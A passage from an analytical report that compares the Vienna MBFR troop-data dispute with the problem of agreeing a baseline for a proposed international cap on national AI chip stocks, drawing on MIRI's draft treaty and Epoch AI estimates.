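The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Report on the Withdrawal of Soviet Troops from Eastern Europe* (1990) has the same limitation. It lists 6,000 servicemen and 120 tanks due to leave Hungary, which was outside the reduction area. Such a record can confirm a withdrawal, but reconstructing an earlier garrison would also require its personnel rolls and a history of every unit that had arrived or left.

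The evidence so far suggests that the Eastern figures for the three East European armies greatly undercounted men in uniform. Some of the omissions probably resulted from a narrower definition, and Soviet leaders knew that the figures misleadingly suggested equality between the two sides. The gap between the Eastern and Western figures for Soviet troops may reflect a false declaration, a narrower definition, a Western overestimate, or some combination of these.

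### The West German army and the 50 per cent rule

If Soviet leaders knew the Pact had more men, they had good reason to avoid a formula that required both sides to reduce to the same level. They also wanted to restrict the West German armed forces in particular. Walter Schütze, in the volume edited by Lellouche and Paolini, puts these at 495,000 men, against 506,000 Soviet troops on the central front.

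Schütze also sees a political purpose in limits confined to Central Europe. They would have given West Germany a special status, loosened its ties to the three Western powers and encouraged closer relations between the two German states. This would have helped consolidate the division of Germany, which the Soviet Union wanted the West to accept.

National ceilings would have served both purposes. Brady explains the Eastern concern by noting that Britain, Belgium, the Netherlands and the United States were under pressure to reduce their active forces in the early 1970s. Only West Germany seemed able to make up for such reductions.

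The International Institute for Strategic Studies' figures for 1975 show how this could have happened. West Germany had 345,000 ground troops in the reduction area, and the other NATO participants had 397,000. If these allies had cut their forces by a fifth, to about 318,000, West Germany could have added 37,000 troops, for a total of 382,000, without NATO exceeding a common collective ceiling of 700,000.

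NATO objected to national ceilings for much the same reason that the East wanted them. If Belgium had cut its army under a national ceiling, only Belgium could have replaced those soldiers. National ceilings would also have given the Soviet Union a treaty right to object to the size of the West German army. The allies would accept separate limits only for American and Soviet ground forces.

By July 1980 the East had reduced its demand to the 50 per cent rule, which would have limited any one country to 450,000 of its alliance's 900,000 ground and air personnel. Schütze points out that only West Germany in NATO could come close to that limit.

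| Ground and air forces in the area, 1975 (Western estimate) | Strength | Reduction needed to reach 450,000 |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 462,000 | 12,000 |
| Soviet Union | 505,000 | 55,000 |

On these figures, the rule would have required a much larger cut from the Soviet Union than from West Germany. Its main value to the Soviet side was that it would have stopped the West German army from expanding as allied forces withdrew. The Soviet cut would have counted toward the large reductions that the Pact would have had to make under an equal ceiling anyway.

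The East's aim of limiting the West German army explains much of its position in the 1970s, and Bluth's archival work supports this explanation. It explains less convincingly why the talks still failed in 1986. The East had accepted a collective freeze in 1980, and its 50 per cent rule resembled an idea that Helmut Schmidt himself had suggested. Both sides' last proposals would have frozen NATO's total for several years, and a Soviet government worried mainly about West German expansion had some reason to accept that. West Germany could still have replaced departing allied troops within the collective total, but the first American withdrawal was to be only 5,000 men.

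The evidence better supports the other half of Bluth's explanation, the wish to preserve an advantage. He finds that Soviet military leaders believed the conventional balance was shifting in the West's favour during the 1980s. Officers who expected NATO's new weapons to make their forces more vulnerable would have been reluctant to give up an advantage in numbers or let inspectors see how well their divisions were manned.

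### Western reasons to keep talking

According to Brady, the United States and its allies had also entered the talks partly to hold off unilateral American withdrawals, a goal they could achieve without an agreement. Brady also describes both alliances as entering the talks without a clear strategy for reaching an agreement.

Washington tolerated ten years without results partly because the long argument over numbers kept American troops in Germany, so it lost little by insisting on agreed data. The American options paper of 1983 warned that the talks might no longer keep the troops there because they had produced nothing, and by then Washington had a reason to show progress.

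Some Western leaders also seem not to have much wanted the cuts they were proposing. Reagan complained in October 1985 that withdrawing 13,000 men was too much, and the December offer was for 5,000. The West wanted Soviet formations to leave with their tanks, but for years it insisted on choosing individually which Americans to withdraw. Schütze considers NATO's earlier refusal to withdraw whole units with their equipment one of the major obstacles to progress.

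But a Western preference for talking cannot explain why the East turned down the 1985 offer. The United States had proposed a small cut that its own military could accept, and the allies had publicly committed themselves to it. If the East had agreed to the inspections, NATO would have found it very awkward to withdraw the offer. Some officials may have expected a refusal when they asked for 30 inspections a year, but that is speculation, and NATO had practical reasons to want strict verification of a freeze with no agreed baseline.

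### A screen for a deadlock

Schütze argues that the data dispute served mainly to hide the deadlock in the negotiations. He calls the talks "an exercise in double tomfoolery", in which each side tried to limit the other's options without accepting real military constraints itself. In their foreword, Lellouche and Paolini argue more broadly that the United States and the Soviet Union preferred to keep Europe stable by maintaining the status quo, and so had little interest in reducing their forces by agreement.

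The shrinking proposals fit this view. In 1973 the West had asked for the withdrawal of 68,000 Soviet soldiers, and by 1986 both sides were discussing 11,500. According to Lellouche and Paolini's volume, NATO knew the first withdrawals would be only symbolic. The two sides had meanwhile agreed on most of the principles that had divided them at the start, including equal ceilings, collective reductions and the need for some verification. They still could not sign a treaty that would have removed about 2 per cent of the American and Soviet ground troops in the area.

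Yet the theory of a mutual screen is hard to test, because almost any refusal can count as evidence that a government preferred the status quo. It also assumes the two alliances were more united than they were. West Germany and Britain pressed Reagan to drop the demand for prior data, and Schütze himself describes their initiative as a rare case of the European allies giving the talks some impetus. They would have had little reason to do this if they had wanted the deadlock to continue.

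The dispute also affected the size of the proposed cuts, whatever use governments made of it. Under a ceiling of 700,000, the two sets of figures for 1976 would have required cuts that differed by 157,000 men. NATO could not have ignored a gap that large, even if every delegation had been eager to sign.

### The test of 1985 and 1986

NATO's offer of December 1985 dropped the requirement that data be agreed before signature. It is the closest the talks came to a test of whether that requirement was the main obstacle. If it had been, the offer should have led to serious bargaining over the remaining terms. Instead, the East matched NATO's figure for Soviet withdrawals and rejected most of the verification. This counts against the claim, made by Sir Geoffrey Howe among others, that prior agreement on data had been the main obstacle.

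The test was flawed because NATO still wanted figures for individual battalions within about a year of a treaty taking effect, and inspectors would check them. If the East's declared totals were too low, this exchange would have exposed them. A government with false figures therefore had as much reason to refuse the new offer as the old one, and so did a government with accurate figures that regarded the strength of its divisions as a military secret.

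Schütze describes the remaining disagreement as one about military freedom. NATO wanted to observe movements inside the reduction area and from Soviet territory towards it, while the Pact wanted verification that would not restrict Soviet operations at all. On this account, the quarrel over troop totals was part of the Soviet Union's wider refusal to let outsiders examine its army. That fits the earlier refusal to provide divisional data, the exemption for rotating units and the vague promises to exchange information.

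Secrecy continued even after Gorbachev decided on large cuts. Politburo minutes published by the Wilson Center Digital Archive show Shevardnadze complaining in December 1988 that the defence ministry wanted only "permissible" openness about the withdrawals. The ministry proposed even this only for troops leaving allied countries. Yazov, who had urged his Pact colleagues in July to publish exact totals, now asked whether the Soviet Union should "reveal the entire structure" of its forces just for the sake of more glasnost.

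At the same meeting, Yazov presented a plan to withdraw six divisions from Eastern Europe in two years. In December 1979 NATO had asked the Soviets to withdraw three, and the two sides had spent years arguing over how many troops would remain afterward. The Soviet leadership could now withdraw twice as many divisions without settling that question, because it no longer thought its position in Europe depended on them.

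## Declaring a baseline for a cap on national AI computing power

To cap national stocks of AI computing power, governments would have to agree on how much each side already has, or find a way around that question, which the Vienna delegations never resolved. No such cap is in force. Researchers have drafted several agreements to limit advanced AI. Most would require states to declare their chips or data centres, but mainly so that inspectors could check what people do with them.

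### What the proposals would limit

Companies train and run AI systems on specialized processors called AI chips, which they install by the thousand in data centres. A cap on national AI computing power would limit how much of this hardware a country could have. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

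Most proposals limit the computation used to train a single system rather than a country's total computing power. A country could obey such a limit with any number of chips, provided nobody used too many of them for too long on one system. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), despite its title, was also about the computation used to develop AI.

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that wants to prevent the development of AI much smarter than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. It sets no ceiling on the number of chips in a country.

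Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals, including this one. Seven call for a registry of chip locations, six would track chip production and two would cap it. None of the policies they compared would cap a country's whole stock. Such a cap is therefore hypothetical, but it would need declarations much like those MIRI has drafted.

### The MIRI declaration rules

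Under the draft, states would declare every "covered chip cluster" in their jurisdiction to an international technical body. A cluster is covered if it has more computing capacity than 16 H100s or more memory than they have (1,280 gigabytes). Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if their machines are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over a network.

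- Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each state submits a register of its clusters. It gives the location, type and quantity of the chips, how they are connected, and their serial numbers or other unique identifiers where available.
- Each state updates its register at least every 90 days.
- States give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and the technical body must approve the move.
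- Broken, surplus and decommissioned chips count as working chips until the technical body has certified their destruction.
- Monitors follow new chips from the factory until someone installs them in a declared cluster. Factories where this is impossible must stop making them.

The 120-day deadline looks optimistic given the timetable in the draft's own appendix. In that timetable, governments find clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth, but take up to two years to find the smallest covered clusters. The first registers would probably be incomplete even if every government acted honestly.

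An undercount of chips would matter less for a limit on training than for a cap on stocks. Under the MIRI draft, an undeclared cluster is dangerous because someone might use it for prohibited training, but nobody needs to add up the registers. Under a national cap, the registers would supply the baseline, so each chip missing from them would reduce the cut its owner's country had to make.

A stock cap would also be simpler to verify. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes undeclared uses of declared clusters from undeclared clusters. Under a stock cap, inspectors would need to look only for undeclared hardware. They would not have to find out what the declared chips were computing, information that companies and armies have strong reasons to keep secret.

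### How well outsiders can estimate national stocks

The research group Epoch AI publishes the main open estimates of the world's AI chips. Its *AI Chip Sales* bases them mostly on company revenue, prices and media reports, because chipmakers do not consistently disclose exact sales. Most of the 90 per cent confidence intervals span a factor of about two. Epoch AI is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon's own chips. The estimates count chips delivered to customers, including any not yet installed or no longer in use.

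These intervals are much wider than the 15 per cent margin that the CIA and DIA gave for their 1973 estimate of Warsaw Pact manpower. But they apply to particular chips and periods, so the error in the overall total may be smaller. Intelligence agencies may also have better information.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives Epoch AI's worldwide total as 20 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten give 20.2 million but describe them as chips. ChinaTalk's unit is almost certainly right, because it fits Epoch AI's other figures. Confusing the two units is harmless in a research paper, but in a treaty register it could change a country's total considerably, since a new chip can have several times the capacity of an old one.

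According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to particular companies and attributes another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

A national total can depend heavily on the counting rule, as China's does. The table combines estimates by Epoch AI and ChinaTalk, which used somewhat different methods.

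| What the total includes | China's compute, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Chips bought legally or made in China | about 1.1 million |
| These, plus smuggled chips | about 1.8 million |
| These, plus chips abroad that Chinese users rent | about 2.8 million |

ChinaTalk gives a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million for the last figure. The largest total is about two and a half times the smallest. In Vienna the Western estimate of Pact ground forces was only about a fifth higher than the Eastern figure.

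The smuggled chips are the least certain part. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the upper end, most of the AI compute in China would have been smuggled.

The researchers reached this figure in two ways. They added up chips that had allegedly left legitimate supply chains, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases. They also estimated how many dealers in China sell such chips and how many chips each dealer handles. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. Their similarity is reassuring, but both methods used some of the same cases and news reports. Much of the uncertainty comes from the share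 of smuggling that investigators detect, which could plausibly be from 10 to 80 per cent.

Other estimates are broadly similar and just as uncertain. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000. Official trade records also conflict. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The research organization C4ADS (2026) used Chinese government records and trade data to trace three routes by which restricted chips probably reach Chinese users, including direct acquisition by universities and research institutes.

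An honest Chinese declaration would have to include smuggled chips, which would give American prosecutors a list of goods exported in breach of American law. If China left them out, American analysts would find the declaration too low by several hundred thousand H100-equivalents. The Chinese government may not know the true number, since private dealers and their customers arranged many of the purchases. Negotiators would probably need to promise that nobody could use the registers to bring smuggling cases.

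Researchers can also use satellite images, building permits and company statements to find data centres and estimate their capacity. By September 2026 the database described in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute, at 86 sites. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of these sites are Chinese, and attributes this to the limits of open sources rather than to where companies are building. Coverage is therefore weakest for China, the country whose declaration the United States would most want to check.

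The United States would find it easier to declare its own baseline. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Their purchase records would supply most of an American baseline, although some of their chips are in other countries.

### An invented example

Northland and Southland, the two neighbours from the earlier example, now agree to cap their compute stocks at 1.5 million H100-equivalents each. Northland declares that it has 2 million, but Southland estimates that Northland has 2.8 million.

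| Northland's chips | Northland's declaration | Southland's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Running in known data centres | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| In warehouses | not counted | 200,000 |
| Rented in a third country | not counted | 250,000 |
| Held by the army | not counted | 100,000 |
| Apparently imported, location unknown | not counted | 250,000 |
| Total | 2,000,000 | 2,800,000 |
| Cut needed to reach the cap | 500,000 | 1,300,000 |

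As in Vienna, the two sides' figures for the required cut differ by the whole discrepancy, and the disputed chips make up about 60 per cent of the larger figure. If Northland scraps 500,000 H100-equivalents, it will consider itself exactly at the cap, while Southland will still count 2.3 million.

The two governments could settle 450,000 of the 800,000 disputed chips by agreeing whether to count stored and rented ones. Even if they agreed to count the army's chips, Southland would still have only an estimate of their number. No counting rule could settle the last 250,000, which may be hidden in Northland, may have gone to another country, or may never have existed.

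### Which chips belong in the total

**Chips in storage.** The MIRI rules count surplus chips, which is the safer choice for a stock cap because an owner can later install a stored chip in a declared or secret data centre. But a stored chip uses no electricity and needs no cooling, so outsiders lose their best means of finding it. Unfinished chips are even harder to account for. The industry analysts SemiAnalysis describe a "die bank" on which the Chinese company Huawei has drawn, a stock of processor dies (bare pieces of silicon that become working chips after packaging) made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. A register of finished chips would leave out such a reserve.

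If a Chinese company rents chips that an American company owns and keeps in Malaysia, the chips could count towards the Malaysian total by location, the American total by ownership or the Chinese total by use. MIRI's draft counts chips by location. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts them by ownership, although most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. A location rule is the easiest for inspectors to apply, but a country could get under its cap by moving its work to a state outside the agreement. NATO had the same worry about Soviet troops moving from the reduction area to Hungary.

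The draft covers all clusters in a state's jurisdiction, and its declaration rules make no exception for armies. A state could move surplus chips to any exempt organization, as the Soviet army transferred three divisions to the navy in 1990. The argument for a military exception is that a register of military clusters would also be a list of targets. Inspectors might accept more restricted access to military sites, provided the chips there still counted toward the cap.

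Gamers and designers own powerful consumer graphics processors that can also run AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no sharp boundary between these and AI chips, so they rely on the size of the cluster. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer computers, so the threshold of 16 H100s excludes most households. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) likewise recommends excluding as much hardware as possible if it could not support a large training run.

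The threshold works better for a training limit than for a national total. Ten thousand separate sets of 16 H100s would each fall below it but total 160,000 H100-equivalents. A cap on the national total would need either a lower threshold, which would cover many more owners, or an agreed allowance for small holdings.

**Differences in chip performance.** Counting chips would encourage states to replace old models with faster ones. Converting chips into H100-equivalents removes that incentive. In Epoch AI's smuggling data, for example, 400 older A100s count as 126 H100-equivalents, while about 80,000 mostly newer chips count as 141,000. But the conversion relies on manufacturers' specifications, and actual performance can differ.

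The unit is not quite settled either. MIRI compares chips by their speed in 16-bit arithmetic and Epoch AI by their speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but faster. Epoch AI says this choice seldom matters. Measuring electrical power instead would make a larger difference. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, citing Epoch AI's data, puts China's share of world AI compute at about 11 per cent when measured in gigawatts, but the 1.12 million H100-equivalents attributed to China are between 5 and 6 per cent of the world total. The two figures may not cover the same chips, but a country whose chips do less work per watt would have good reason to object to a power limit.

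### How far the comparison with soldiers holds

Scher and colleagues take their precedents mainly from agreements on warships, nuclear and chemical weapons, and missiles. The comparison with the Vienna talks is this report's own inference from the two sets of evidence, not an argument taken from the proposals discussed here.

Chips have a major advantage over soldiers for verification because they come from very few factories. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Manufacturers' records could therefore provide a second count, independent of the owner's declaration, whereas NATO had no such records for Polish conscripts. The advantage is smaller for chips that Chinese factories make for Chinese customers, because the records would also be Chinese.

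Inspectors could also check chips individually by serial number, which would make it much harder to show them the same chips at two sites. Soldiers can move to another barracks before a visit, and inspectors cannot tell whether the men they see are the ones on the list. The American analysts of 1983 doubted that inspectors could ever count soldiers directly, but counting chips in an open data hall mostly takes time and access.

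Large data centres are also hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling. The table uses figures from Koopmanschap and Barten. The last column is a simple calculation of the number of sites of each size needed to hide 500,000 H100-equivalents.

| Size of site, in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What outsiders can see | Sites needed to hide 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | very large power and cooling equipment | 5 |
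| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 500 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | little, since it fits in a 12-metre container | 5,000 |

One automated method of finding data centres in satellite images recognized every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. A government could therefore hide a single small site quite easily, but to hide a large part of its national stock it would need hundreds of small sites, with staff, suppliers and electricity bills. This makes a cap on stocks easier to check than a ban on small clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten still think a state could conceal a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if it made a deliberate effort.

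Electricity records could reveal some smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, finds that even a small cluster with its own meter stands out because it draws a lot of power day and night. A cluster that shares a large factory's meter does not stand out, so inspectors would have to visit many possible hosts to find one. The method also depends on utilities handing over their data, which a rival government could forbid.

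Baker and colleagues warn of undeclared clusters inside known data centres, much like extra men in existing Soviet units. Unlike extra soldiers, who needed little more than beds and food, extra chips need more power and cooling, so meters inside the site could limit how many chips could be hidden there.

Secrecy might also be a smaller obstacle to declaring computing power than it was to declaring the strength of Soviet divisions. Baker and colleagues argue that information about who owns chips and data centres is less directly useful to competitors than information about what the chips are used for. This is plausible for commercial sites, but a state that regarded its AI data centres as military assets would be more reluctant to disclose their locations.

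The biggest disadvantage of counting chips rather than troops is that the stock grows much faster. Western estimates of Pact ground forces rose by 4 per cent between 1973 and 1976. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A stock that triples in a year grows by about 44 per cent in 120 days, the time MIRI would allow for the first register, and by 31 per cent in the 90 days between updates. If negotiators spent a year arguing over a baseline, it would omit most of the chips in existence by the end of that year.

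States would therefore have to agree on a common reference date and stop or record new deliveries from then on. Even a small difference in dates could produce a large discrepancy between counts, although such differences never explained the dispute over troop numbers in the MBFR talks.

### Ways to avoid or narrow a dispute over the baseline

States could cap the production or delivery of new chips and leave existing stocks alone. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would partly do this. Monitors would need to watch a small number of factories, and states would not have to agree on how many chips each country already had. This resembles the freezes proposed in Vienna, but new chips would be much easier to detect than added troops.

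Scher and colleagues object that monitoring only new chips is not enough, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total. That share might not shrink, either. If stocks kept tripling every year, today's chips would be a ninth of the total after two years, and mistakes about them would soon matter little. But a strict limit on production would prevent that growth, so the old chips, and any uncertainty about them, would remain important until they wore out.

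A limit on new chips would also preserve existing inequalities if every country received the same number or the same percentage increase. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so China would object much as NATO did to equal percentage cuts. Giving China a larger share of new chips could correct this, but calculating how much larger would require an estimate of both countries' existing stocks.

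States could instead declare only data centres above a certain size, perhaps 10 megawatts, and accept a limit on the capacity of each or on their combined power. Other states could check much of this by satellite without the declaring state's cooperation. MIRI's staged timetable begins with the largest clusters for similar reasons.

A limit on the number of sites alone would do little to cap computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. A limit on electrical power would track capacity more closely, but states could still add capacity by installing more efficient chips. They could also divide large data centres into sites just below the threshold, although this would cost money and make the chips harder to use together.

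Each state could set its own ceiling on computing power, as European states did for military personnel in 1992, and so avoid an argument over parity. But the loose personnel limits were acceptable because a separate treaty limited weapons. Computing power has no equivalent treaty, so a generous ceiling would provide little protection.

Rapid growth would also make such limits hard to choose. A government that set its ceiling at twice its present stock would reach it in less than eight months if the stock kept tripling each year, so it might name a much higher number or insist on frequent revisions. Other states would still need to count its chips once it approached the ceiling.

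**Inspecting before declaring a final baseline.** In 1983 the United States suggested inspecting a sample of military units before any cuts. This would make more sense for chips than for troops, because inspectors could compare the serial numbers of chips in data centers with the manufacturers' sales records.

States could exchange provisional registers, let inspectors test them, and correct them without penalty before fixing the baseline. If a tenth of the sites on a register had false totals, inspectors who checked 30 sites at random would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false total. They could also look for chips that manufacturers had sold but no register listed, which a sample of declared sites would not reveal.

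Scher and colleagues outline one possible path with similar early steps. The United States and China would first make limited declarations about chips, then confidentially exchange data centre locations and capacities each year, and only later negotiate binding limits. Both governments would learn where their figures differed before those differences determined how much each had to cut.

Some chips would probably remain unexplained, especially smuggled ones, because the manufacturer's records would end with the front company that bought them. Governments could reserve part of a country's allowance for these chips until someone found them or showed that they had gone elsewhere. In the invented example, Southland might ask Northland to leave 250,000 H100-equivalents of its cap unused. Northland would object to leaving room for chips it said it did not have, but the argument would be over 250,000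 H100-equivalents instead of 800,000.
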